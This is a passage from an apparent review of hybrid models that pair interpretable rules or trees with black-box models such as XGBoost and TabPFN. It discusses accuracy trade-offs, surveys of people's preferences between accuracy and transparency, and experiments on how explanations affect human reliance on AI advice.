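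Letting the hybrid hand up to a quarter of cases to the black box removed most of the larger gaps. It came within one point of XGBoost on 23 of the 25 datasets and was more than two points behind only on Rl. When it could hand over about 40% of cases, it came within 2% of XGBoost on all 25. None of the earlier hybrid methods that Heile and colleagues tested could match that without handing over most cases.

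The 40% figure describes the hardest of these 25 datasets, and a new one could be harder, so a bank shouldn't treat it as a guarantee. Heile and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each dataset, using the share of test cases that each model passed on. They didn't look at the test outcomes when choosing, so this is less serious than it may sound. When they used the share of training cases instead, the results were almost the same except on a dataset of 108 records.

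The comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. Heile and colleagues tried 2,520 combinations of settings for their own method but only 60 to 270 for each of the earlier hybrid methods. They gave HybridCORELS ten minutes per search, while Ferry and colleagues had allowed an hour. They also trained its black box on the candidate rules instead of the original features. They didn't test companion rule lists (CRL), so the experiment can't confirm that multistage trees are more accurate than CRL at the same transparency, though they may well be.

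Schwartz and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less for the first explained cases than for later ones. When they searched for the best trees that decided at least 25% of cases, average accuracy over 15 datasets was 86.1%. It fell by 0.7 percentage points, to 85.4%, when the trees had to decide at least half of cases, and by another 1.3 points, to 84.1%, when they had to decide at least three quarters.

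Users who want every prediction explained can end the chain with an interpretable model instead of a black box. Heile and colleagues found that a chain ending in an ordinary tree was in most cases much more accurate than a single near-optimal tree. A chain ending in an additive model with pairwise feature interactions nearly matched one ending in XGBoost on some datasets but was clearly worse on others, including the phishing data.

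Another tree-based hybrid lets users change the level of transparency after training. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpret When Possible*, describe THIN, which trains one decision tree under the guidance of a black box. THIN sends a case to the black box when the case is too close to the tree's decision boundary, where a small change in its features would change the tree's prediction. A bank could adjust the required distance without retraining either model. Lowering it would give more customers an explained decision, and those who already got one would still get one.

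Li and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading black boxes. They call the tree compact, but Heile and colleagues put its size at 100 to 1,000 leaves. A loan officer could still read the conditions that applied to one customer, but would struggle to understand the whole tree. An explanation of the prediction would also have to include the customer's distance from the boundary, because another customer in the same leaf might get a prediction from the black box.

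### How accurate the black box is on hard cases

A hybrid gives its black box the cases that simple rules handle badly, and the black box often handles them badly too. Heile and colleagues report how accurate the original XGBoost model was on the cases that their trees passed on:

| Dataset | XGBoost on all cases | XGBoost on the cases passed on |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Adult | 87.0% | 70.7% |
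| Online shopping | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Phishing | 97.3% | 88.0% |
| Pol (a benchmark dataset) | 98.5% | 91.7% |

They also compared a single defer tree's error on the cases it decided with the black box's error on the cases the tree deferred. On the phishing data, the tree was wrong about 0.7% of the websites it decided, and the black box was wrong about 11.8% of the rest. On Pol, the figures were 0.07% and 6.6%. The black box's error was higher on all nine datasets they list, but more than ten times the tree's only on these two. On COMPAS, the gap was small, 32% for the tree and 36% for the black box, because even the easiest cases are hard to predict.

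So telling users only that the black box is "more accurate" can mislead them, because the claim compares two models on the same cases. Suppose an analyst has seen the phishing rules get more than 99 websites in 100 right. The rules pass on the next website, so the analyst uses the black box and expects it to be even more reliable. It will probably still do better than a rule would on that website, but it is wrong about one in eight of the websites the rules pass on. Its overall accuracy of 97% is misleading here too, because that average includes all the easy websites.

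The high error could have a cause besides difficult cases. As with CRL, the black box may look too accurate on the records it was trained on, and a tree would then tend to pass it the cases it had memorised.

Heile and colleagues trained the trees with predictions for records that the black box had not seen. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the six datasets they tested, and it fell slightly on five, so memorised training data seems unlikely to be the main problem for their method. Nobody has run the same test on CRL, whose search works differently.

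### Stronger black boxes

Most of these comparisons use boosted trees or random forests, which may no longer be the most accurate black boxes. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables that can make predictions about a new table without further training. According to *TabPFN-3*, its developers' technical report, these models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized datasets.

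Independent comparisons are more mixed. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), which uses eight clinical datasets, TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes data (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease data (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.027 and 0.033.

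A better black box makes an explained prediction relatively less accurate, even if the rules stay the same. Heile and colleagues tested an earlier version of TabPFN on five of their datasets, both alone and as the black box in a hybrid that could pass on up to 25% of cases:

| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | TabPFN | Hybrid with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers leaving) | 94.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
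| COMPAS | 67.3% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| FICO | 70.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Student (passing a course) | 82.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.2% |

On the churn data, replacing XGBoost with TabPFN increased the single tree's disadvantage from 1.5 to 3.0 points. On COMPAS, FICO and phishing, the change added only 0.2 or 0.3 points, and on the student data the single tree was the most accurate model. The differences on FICO and the student data are well within the variation between test splits.

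These results fit the argument from noise, since a stronger black box can gain little accuracy on data like COMPAS. The Churn data evidently contained a pattern that XGBoost missed. The hybrid also benefited from this pattern and was more accurate than XGBoost alone, while explaining at least three quarters of its predictions.

An organisation that replaces its black box should measure the loss of accuracy again, because a companion rule that was one point less accurate than the old black box might be three points less accurate than the new one.

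### Images and text

Rules need features that people can understand, but a photograph has only pixels. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used a concept bottleneck model, in which one network turns each image into a list of concepts and a second model predicts the label from that list. They worked with photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 concepts. In the standard version, the second model is a network with about 60,000 parameters. They replaced it with a decision tree of at most eight levels that could pass difficult photographs to a black box working directly from the pixels.

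This hybrid was as accurate as the standard concept model when the tree classified 57% of the photographs. Concept models tend to be less accurate than networks that aren't restricted to concepts, so explaining that share of predictions may still lose accuracy compared with the black box. The explanation also covers only the step from concepts to species. If the first network mistakes a shadow for a black wing, the tree's path accurately shows how the tree reached the species, but nobody can trace why the network detected a black wing.

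This is a single experiment on one dataset, and Schwartz and colleagues call for a systematic study. There is even less evidence on text. The closest Heile and colleagues come to testing text is a spam dataset that describes each email by features such as how often certain words appear. On that dataset, the hybrid was 95.0% accurate, compared with 95.3% for XGBoost and 92.5% for a single tree. But the emails were already in table form, so the result is weak evidence about contracts or medical notes, where the meaning depends on whole sentences.

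### The average loss and the loss on one case

Almost all of these figures are averages over every case, but a user decides about one case at a time. The multistage trees make it possible to estimate how different the two losses are. Suppose a single tree does as well as the hybrid on the cases that the hybrid's trees decide. The whole difference between them then comes from the cases that the hybrid passes on:

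| Dataset | Accuracy lost by explaining every case (points) | Share the hybrid passed on | Loss on those cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.7 | 22.2% | 3 |
| California | 2.1 | 21.1% | 10 |
| Phishing | 2.0 | 18.7% | 11 |
| Wine | 4.5 | 19.8% | 23 |

These estimates are rough because the two models may not be equally accurate on the easier cases. But they suggest that a two-point loss in overall accuracy can mean a ten-point loss for someone whose case is hard.

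Even within the hard cases, the loss of accuracy is uneven. Of every thousand websites in the phishing data, the hybrid passes about 187 on to the black box. If the estimate is right, the black box gets about 22 of these wrong, and the single tree would get about 42 wrong. Because there are only two possible labels, the two models must then disagree on between 20 and 64 of the 187 websites. On the rest, they make the same prediction, so choosing the explained one loses no accuracy.

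When the black box and the tree disagree, the black box is right at least 65% of the time and the tree at most 35%. An analyst who sees only the tree's explained prediction for one of the 187 websites should expect to lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy by using it instead of the black box's. If the analyst sees both predictions, using the tree's loses no accuracy when they match, but lowers the chance of being right by at least 30 points when they differ.

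## What people choose, and how the choice is put to them

Whether an explanation is worth losing 11 or 30 points of accuracy depends partly on the user. Pan and colleagues expected users to disagree, and tested this with a survey that presented companion rules alongside a black box.

### The companion survey

Pan and colleagues collected answers from 154 people and removed ten who failed validation questions. Most participants were computer science or business students, and the rest were researchers in fields such as medicine and pharmacy. The participants' average age was 28. Each answered 12 questions, drawn at random from a set of 18, about predicting income, credit risk or reoffending. For every question, they chose between a companion rule and a black box, with an estimated accuracy given for each.

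In one question, the participant plays a judge who will use a prediction of reoffending to decide a sentence. A table describes the offender, who has five charges and two probation officers. The first option is a rule that 66.2% of people with more than one probation officer and no recorded time between violation and hearing will not reoffend, so its accuracy is 66.2%. The second option is 69.3% accurate, and its explanation is "Unknown". The participant picks the model they would prefer to use and trust.

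The results use relative loss, which is the accuracy lost by using the rule divided by the black box's accuracy. In the judge's case, the loss is 3.1 points, or 4.5% in relative terms. About 80% of participants accepted a relative loss of up to 4%, about 60% accepted 5%, and at least 30% accepted 25%. If a black box is right in about 80 cases out of 100, losses of 4%, 5% and 25% correspond to rules that are right in about 77, 76 and 60.

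These figures suggest that most people would use the first rule in the juvenile delinquency list, which loses no accuracy and covers 84% of the children. About 60% might use the second rule, which has a relative accuracy loss of 5.3%. The fourth rule loses 27%, slightly more than the largest loss in the survey.

However, these were only stated choices. Nobody's sentence depended on them, and participants faced no outcome that could make them regret choosing a weak rule. The sample was also young, and participants aged 30 or under were more likely than older ones to choose rules.

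The sharp drop between 4% and 5% may not reflect a real threshold. The 18 questions ranged from a 25% loss to a 5% gain, so only a few can have tested each level of loss. About 96 people answered each question, and a particular rule or scenario could easily have put some of them off.

The rule in the judge's question is also a strange reason for a sentence, because half of it is about information missing from the records. Participants who chose it may have preferred any reason to none, or may not have thought much about what the rule said. A judge who had to read the rule out in court might be less willing to choose it.

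### Choosing a system for an organisation

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) studied a larger and more varied group of 468 people, mostly in the UK. They asked each participant to act as a deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, and to choose one of three systems for one purpose: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95% accurate and not transparent at all.

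Judging by the mean and spread of the answers, about a third of participants chose each system, so about a third gave up 20 points of accuracy for full transparency, a relative loss of 21%. Pan and colleagues found a similar share at 25%, which makes it less likely that their result was specific to students. But these choices were also hypothetical, and some people may have picked B just because it was the middle option.

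The system's purpose affected what people chose. Hunsicker and colleagues' statistical model estimates that about 43% of people chose the most accurate system in medicine, 31% in criminal justice, and 29% in hiring and credit. But the purpose and the other conditions the researchers varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who tend to trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy, and people who like to explore technology were more likely to choose transparency. The researchers measured these traits after people chose, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

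These differences are a reason to let users choose, since no single setting would suit everyone, even within one field. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that providers let deployers select or switch between models.

The researchers also told half the participants that they would have to justify their choice. These participants leaned towards accuracy, even though a system they could explain might seem easier to justify. The effect was no longer significant after excluding people who had failed a check on this instruction, so the researchers declined to interpret it. Participants expected to justify their choice of system, whereas a loan officer who has to justify refusing a particular customer might well want a reason more.

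### Why ratings and choices give different answers

People generally like explanations that don't reduce accuracy. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for AI that reasons as people do, reports a survey comparing such systems with equally accurate ones that hid their process or reasoned like a machine. It found that 86.6% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like system. Most also considered accuracy essential.

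*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people in the US and UK, that tested how much people value explanations when having them means less accuracy. In the first, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 applications, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Later studies confirmed that people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. Their ratings fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

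In the last two studies, people set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they placed it on the accuracy side, and they moved it further toward accuracy when stakes were high or resources scarce. These same conditions had also made them rate explanations as more important.

This preference for accuracy was modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have leaned the other way. The slider may also have pushed answers towards accuracy, because one end represented an AI that was not at all accurate, which would be useless however well people understood it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which might have made it seem more important. Users of a companion model typically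 give up a few points of accuracy, much less than at that end of the slider.

The ratings and the slider answers are compatible, because a rating measures whether people want an explanation, while a forced choice measures whether they want it more than a particular amount of accuracy. The results of forced choices therefore depend heavily on how much accuracy researchers ask people to give up.

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) appears to contradict the slider result. The researchers asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose 12 times between three imaginary medical AI systems, or reject all three. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each one mattered. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight,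 explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

But even the worst system on offer performed as well as a doctor, while the worst option for explanation was to give none. In this method, a feature's weight reflects the difference between its best and worst levels, so performance could not count for much. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the weight of performance. On their preference scale, going from no explanation to one that fell short of a doctor's was worth 0.57, about the same as going from a doctor's level of performance to a significantly better one (0.59).

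Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did include AI systems that were worse than a general practitioner. They asked 3,000 US adults to choose from pairs of clinic visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner, the largest effect in the survey. Matching a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of those points. Improving from that level to better than a specialist added the remaining 13.4, less than the 18.4 points that a clinician's presence added.

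Bracic and colleagues' results suggest that people care most about accuracy when it might fall below a competent professional's, although they did not ask about explanations. Users may therefore accept a companion rule that is slightly less accurate than the black box, as long as it still matches an experienced loan officer or doctor. A screen that compares the rule only with the black box does not show users whether it meets that standard.

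*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a survey on skin cancer diagnosis that used a similar method. Patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and accuracy 20.6%. Accuracy may have counted for more than in Denmark because the options included an AI that was worse than the average dermatologist. Dermatologists who took the survey gave more weight to accuracy (33%) than to explainability (20%). About 42% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decision.

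Higher accuracy can partly make up for a missing explanation. In another survey that Hekler and Buettner cite, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained AI that was 90% accurate, while 57.8% were uncomfortable with one that was more than 98% accurate.

### Why health care and criminal justice differ

The clearest contrast between fields comes from van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They organised two citizens' juries in England, in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 members of the public in each. For five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed the evidence and voted on which of three systems to use in four situations. The first system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second matched an expert and gave partial explanations, and the third beat an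 expert but gave none. These are the votes of all 36 jurors:

| Situation | Full explanation, below expert | Partial explanation, equal to expert | No explanation, better than expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. They noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. Some jurors said of transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who was passed over would have more use for an explanation.

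In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job, so they saw less benefit in predicting who it was. They thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve or, in criminal justice, give an offender something specific to work on. Some also doubted that an AI could predict reoffending at all, and worried about biased data. A high accuracy score isn't very reassuring to someone who distrusts the data, because researchers calculate the score from the same data.

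People may want explanations most when they can act on them or challenge the decision. Hunsicker and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see little point in giving up accuracy for a medical explanation they don't expect to understand.

The jury votes probably overstate the difference between fields. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors. In the other cases, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to it. The jurors also discussed the cases together, so their votes weren't independent. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. When Hunsicker and colleagues collected individual choices, people also favoured accuracy more in medicine, but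 by a much smaller margin.

People sometimes put accuracy first in criminal justice. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants had to trade accuracy against fairness instead of explanation. For decisions about prison, mortgages and insurance, they favoured a system with high bias and no inaccuracy. People's willingness to give up accuracy may therefore depend as much on what they get in return as on the field.

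The jurors' ratings also differed from their choices. Thirteen considered it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one.

Preferences may also differ by role. Jurors mostly imagined being the patient or the defendant, but the user of a companion model is more often the doctor or the loan officer. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although explainability in that survey came with no stated loss of accuracy. Ploug and colleagues cite a study in which industry experts choosing a system for maintaining aircraft turbines gave performance 61% of the weight and explainability 20%.

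### One setting or a choice for each case

The jurors and the participants acting as deployers each chose a system for all future cases. A bank could use a companion model in the same way if a manager or each loan officer decided in advance how many rules to use. Participants in the survey by Pan and colleagues came closer to choosing case by case, because they saw a description of one person at a time.

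The published results don't settle whether a standing setting or a choice for each case suits users better. Suppose people choose the rule 60% of the time at a certain loss of accuracy. If 60% of them always accept that loss and the others never do, a standing setting for each user would work well. But everyone might accept the loss in some cases and not in others, and then only a choice for each case would give them what they want. Comparing each participant's 12 answers would help separate these possibilities, though the questions also differed in topic.

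Choosing also takes time. Hunsicker and colleagues report that participants took an average of 131 seconds to make their single choice. A loan officer would be much faster with practice, but even ten seconds for each of a thousand customers adds up to nearly three hours. Many officers would presumably stop weighing each case and choose the same kind of prediction out of habit. The bank would then have a fixed setting for each of them that nobody had deliberately chosen.

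A compromise would be to set the number of rules in advance and let officers change it in individual cases if they record why. This would save time on ordinary cases and still let officers make an exception for a customer who is likely to appeal.

### The default

If users can make exceptions, the screen needs a default prediction that counts when they do nothing. None of these surveys tested one. Participants had to make an active choice, so a bank can't tell from their answers how many of its staff would leave a default in place.

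The default could have a large effect. In the credit example, two rules cover 700 of every thousand customers. Suppose half the officers never change the default, and the other half use a rule for 80% of the customers it covers. The same officers, with the same preferences, would then give 630 customers a decision with a reason if the rule is the default, but only 280 if the black box is.

The designer who picks the default therefore keeps much of the influence that Pan and colleagues wanted users to have. One reasonable policy is to make the rule the default only where it loses little accuracy. For the juvenile list, the default would be the rule for the first group of children and the black box for the fourth. This is essentially a hybrid model that users can override.

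### How the accuracy appears

Overall accuracy figures can hide a weak rule, such as the fourth rule in the juvenile list. The full list has a relative loss of only 1.2%, and four in five participants surveyed by Pan and colleagues accepted losses more than three times as large. Many people might therefore accept the full list if they saw only the overall figures.

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem for the rule by showing its accuracy on the people it covered, but they described the black box's figure only as its estimated accuracy. A participant could have read the 69.3% in the judge's question as the black box's accuracy on all offenders, which would make the two figures hard to compare. A screen should therefore show which cases each figure describes.

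The accuracy for cases very like the current one may be more relevant to the user, but it is also less certain, because narrower groups contain fewer past cases. If the fourth juvenile rule was right about 11 of 21 children, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A figure of 52.4% looks far more precise than that, so showing "11 of 21" would help warn the user that the estimate is based on few cases.

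The wording may also affect what people choose. In the phishing data, a single tree is 95.3% accurate and the black box 97.3%, which sounds like a small difference. It may sound larger when stated as mistakes, because the tree makes about 47 per thousand websites, about three-quarters more than the black box's 27.

Hunsicker and colleagues tested a simpler version of this contrast. Half the participants read how often each system was right, and half read how often it was wrong. Those who read accuracy rates considered their chosen system more competent and trusted it slightly more. The wording had no clear effect on which system participants chose, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The systems differed in accuracy by at least ten points, so the gaps were obvious with either wording. Wording could matter more when the gap is two points, as it often is with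 companion rules.

### Seeing the predictions before choosing

Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers show users the results of a simple model alongside those of a complex one. Users could then see whether the results match. If they do, users lose no accuracy by choosing the explained prediction.

The drawback is that users can pick the answer they like. Suppose that both of a bank's models would approve 600 of a thousand applicants and refuse 300. They disagree about the other 100, and each would approve 50 of those, so either model alone would approve 650 people. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan could approve 700 by always taking the more favourable prediction, and a very cautious officer could approve as few as 600. Every decision would match the prediction of one of the bank's models, so no single customer's file would look wrong.

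Hiding the black box's prediction until the officer has rejected the rule doesn't prevent this. The officer with the bonus accepts the rule for the 650 applicants it approves. For the other 350, the officer rejects the rule and takes the black box's prediction, which approves another 50, so the total is again 700.

Hiding the rule's prediction is hardly possible, because each companion rule always gives the same label. An officer who has used the list for a week will know which rules lead to refusal. The reliable way to stop people from choosing whichever model gives the answer they want is to have them choose one in advance for all cases. Staff then can't base the choice on what they know about a particular customer, which may or may not lead to better decisions.

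The companion survey can't show how common such picking would be. In the judge's question, participants saw that the rule predicted no reoffending but didn't see the black box's prediction. Someone who chose the rule may have wanted a reason for the sentence or a lenient sentence. Pan and colleagues could have separated these motives by showing some participants the same rule with the opposite prediction.

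A bank that lets staff choose case by case could check its records for a similar pattern by comparing how often each officer accepts rules that predict repayment and rules that predict default, where both kinds lose about the same accuracy. An officer who nearly always accepts the first kind and rejects the second is probably choosing based on the outcome rather than the explanation. The opposite pattern is harder to interpret, because the officer may be too strict or may want a reason to give applicants who are turned down.

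## Whether the choice leads to sound reliance

An officer who picks predictions to earn a bonus is misusing the choice on purpose, but officers who want to decide well can also choose badly. A companion model improves decisions only if people tend to accept a rule when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's prediction. A clerk can distrust a score and still rely on it because the bank requires it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Twenty of the experiments used novices.

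The simplest measures are the shares of right and wrong predictions that people follow. But these also count people who would have given the same answer without any advice. Many experiments therefore record a person's answer before and after the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the right answer.
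- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their answer.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applicants, first alone and then with a model's advice. She and the model are both right about 65 and both wrong about five. Only the model is right about another 20, and only she is right about the last ten. After seeing the advice, she switches to the model's answer for 12 of those 20 and keeps her own for seven of those ten, so the measures are 60% and 70%. She ends up right about 84 applicants, compared with 75 on her own and 85 for the model.

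*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines synergy as a person with a model being more accurate than either alone. To beat the model, the person has to fix more of its mistakes than they add of their own. This officer fixed seven and added eight, ending up with one more mistake than the model alone.

### When a less accurate rule leads to better decisions

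The same arithmetic shows how a companion's rule could lead to better decisions than a more accurate black box. Let p be a model's accuracy, f the share of its right predictions that users follow, and c the share of its wrong predictions that they override. With two possible labels, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so

final accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × c

Suppose the black box is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants and the rule about 870. Users follow every right prediction from the black box and catch 20% of its mistakes. The table compares this with three ways they might respond to the rule:

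| Prediction shown | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions caught | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100% | 20% | 920 |
| Rule | 100% | 50% | 935 |
| Rule | 100% | 30% | 909 |
| Rule | 97% | 50% | 909 |

To match the black box, users must catch at least 38% of the rule's mistakes without rejecting any of its right predictions. Even if they catch half of the mistakes, they lose their advantage over the black box once they wrongly reject about 1.7% of the right predictions, because there are far more right predictions than wrong ones.

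The required catch rate also depends on how much less accurate the rule is. The first rule for predicting juvenile delinquency is as accurate as the black box, so users would do better with it if they caught even slightly more of its mistakes than of the black box's. The fourth is 19 points less accurate, so users would have to catch 40% of its mistakes just to do as well as they would by always following the black box.

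People might catch more mistakes with a rule than with a black box, because they can see what the rule leaves out. Suppose a rule rejects a loan applicant because he is under 25 and has no job, but the loan officer knows he starts work on Monday. She has a good reason to override the rule. With a black box, she can't easily tell whether other information in the file has already made up for his lack of a job. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases, because a formula that predicts people's habits will fail for someone who has just broken a leg.

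An officer without such knowledge has little to gain from overriding the rule. If the rule is right 87% of the time and she overrides it for 100 randomly chosen applicants, she should expect to fix 13 decisions and spoil 87.

### The best a user could do

Some mistakes are unavoidable, so the share of mistakes caught doesn't show how well someone used the available information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider people choosing between their own judgement and an AI's recommendation. They compare these people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each source is to be right in each kind of case. The method works equally well for a choice between a rule and a black box.

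Reliance is measured only on cases where the sources disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell which one a person followed. The baseline is the accuracy of always using the better source, and the benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker. The gap between the two is the most accuracy that choosing case by case can add.

Suppose a rule and a black box disagree about 100 applicants, and the black box is right about 65 of them. The officer can also see that the applicants fall into two groups:

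| Group | Applicants | Black box right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Applicants with a recent change of job | 30 | 9 | 21 |

Always using the black box gives 65 right decisions out of 100. An ideal officer uses it for the 70 ordinary applications and the rule for the other 30, which gives 77. If a real officer also uses the black box for 70 applications but picks them at random, she can expect 56 right decisions, fewer than if she had always used the black box.

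In Guo and colleagues' terms, this officer has no *reliance loss*, because she uses each source as often as the ideal officer does. Her whole shortfall of 21 decisions is *discrimination loss*, which comes from using the sources for the wrong cases. An officer who always uses the black box has only reliance loss. She does as well as anyone can without the rule, but falls 12 decisions short of the ideal officer because she never uses it.

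This distinction changes how to read a well-known 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear overall benefit. They suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

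Their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews found a different problem. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on always following it. A companion model could have the same problem. If nothing users know helps predict when the rule is right and the black box is wrong, choosing case by case can't make their decisions more accurate.

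### A readable model in the clinic

None of the experiments described here let people choose between a companion's rule and a black box. One that comes fairly close compared an interpretable model with a neural network. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist: within three months, within three to twelve months, or not at present. Each optometrist judged five patients alone and then five with each of three kinds of AI advice:

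| Support | Optometrists' accuracy | Agreement with AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Network's recommendation only | 58% | 77% |
| Network's recommendation with its three most important features | 60% | 92% |
| Interpretable scorecard, with the points for each feature | 62% | 85% |

All three kinds of advice helped the optometrists, but the differences in accuracy between them were not statistically significant. The AI was 80% accurate on these patients, so the optometrists would have done much better by always following it.

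On a separate test set, the network was 77% accurate and the scorecard 71%. The experiment did not test this trade-off, because Gomez and colleagues chose 20 patients for whom both models made the same recommendations, 16 right and four wrong. Only the explanations differed, so the scorecard's lower accuracy couldn't affect the optometrists' decisions.

The published averages imply that optometrists followed right recommendations about 71% of the time without an explanation, 75% with the important features and 78% with the scorecard. If they had behaved the same way with the models' normal accuracies, they would have been right about 56%, 58% and 55% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that the scorecard's small lead could easily disappear in ordinary use.

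The averages also imply that the optometrists agreed with wrong recommendations more often than with right ones. The AI may not have misled them, because three of the four wrong recommendations overstated the urgency, and optometrists often did that without any help. Some may have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. They didn't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't separate these explanations. Each optometrist also saw only one wrong recommendation of each kind.

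*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from eight professionals who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. When they used the AI to check work they had already done, explanations improved their median performance by about 30% compared with using the same AI without explanations. Explanations may help more when people have first formed their own view, though eight participants are too few to establish this. The study also used a neural network with post hoc explanations rather than an interpretable model.

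### Whether a readable rule persuades more than it informs

An explanation that informs people should help them follow right advice and reject wrong advice. One that mainly persuades makes them follow both more often. Casolin and colleagues could tell these effects apart because their 274 participants identified birds in photographs before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right in seven of 12 cases:

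| Advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41% | 89% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Important parts of the image | 33% | 84% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49% | 79% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation clearly did better than plain advice. Explanations that included similar images made people more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. These explanations also seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, so people can apparently understand a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes.

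Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, tested if-then rules and other explanations on loan decisions. Their 179 participants judged four applications, two with right predictions and two with wrong ones, before and after seeing an explanation. They found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but rules did not significantly improve their decisions. Only counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an application that would reverse the prediction, significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 out of four on average, though participants liked them least.

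These were post hoc rules about a random forest, so the results don't show how people would respond to a companion's own rules. A companion rule list does contain some counterfactual information, because the user can see which conditions an applicant would have to stop meeting. The user also has to read further down the list, since a later rule might lead to the same refusal.

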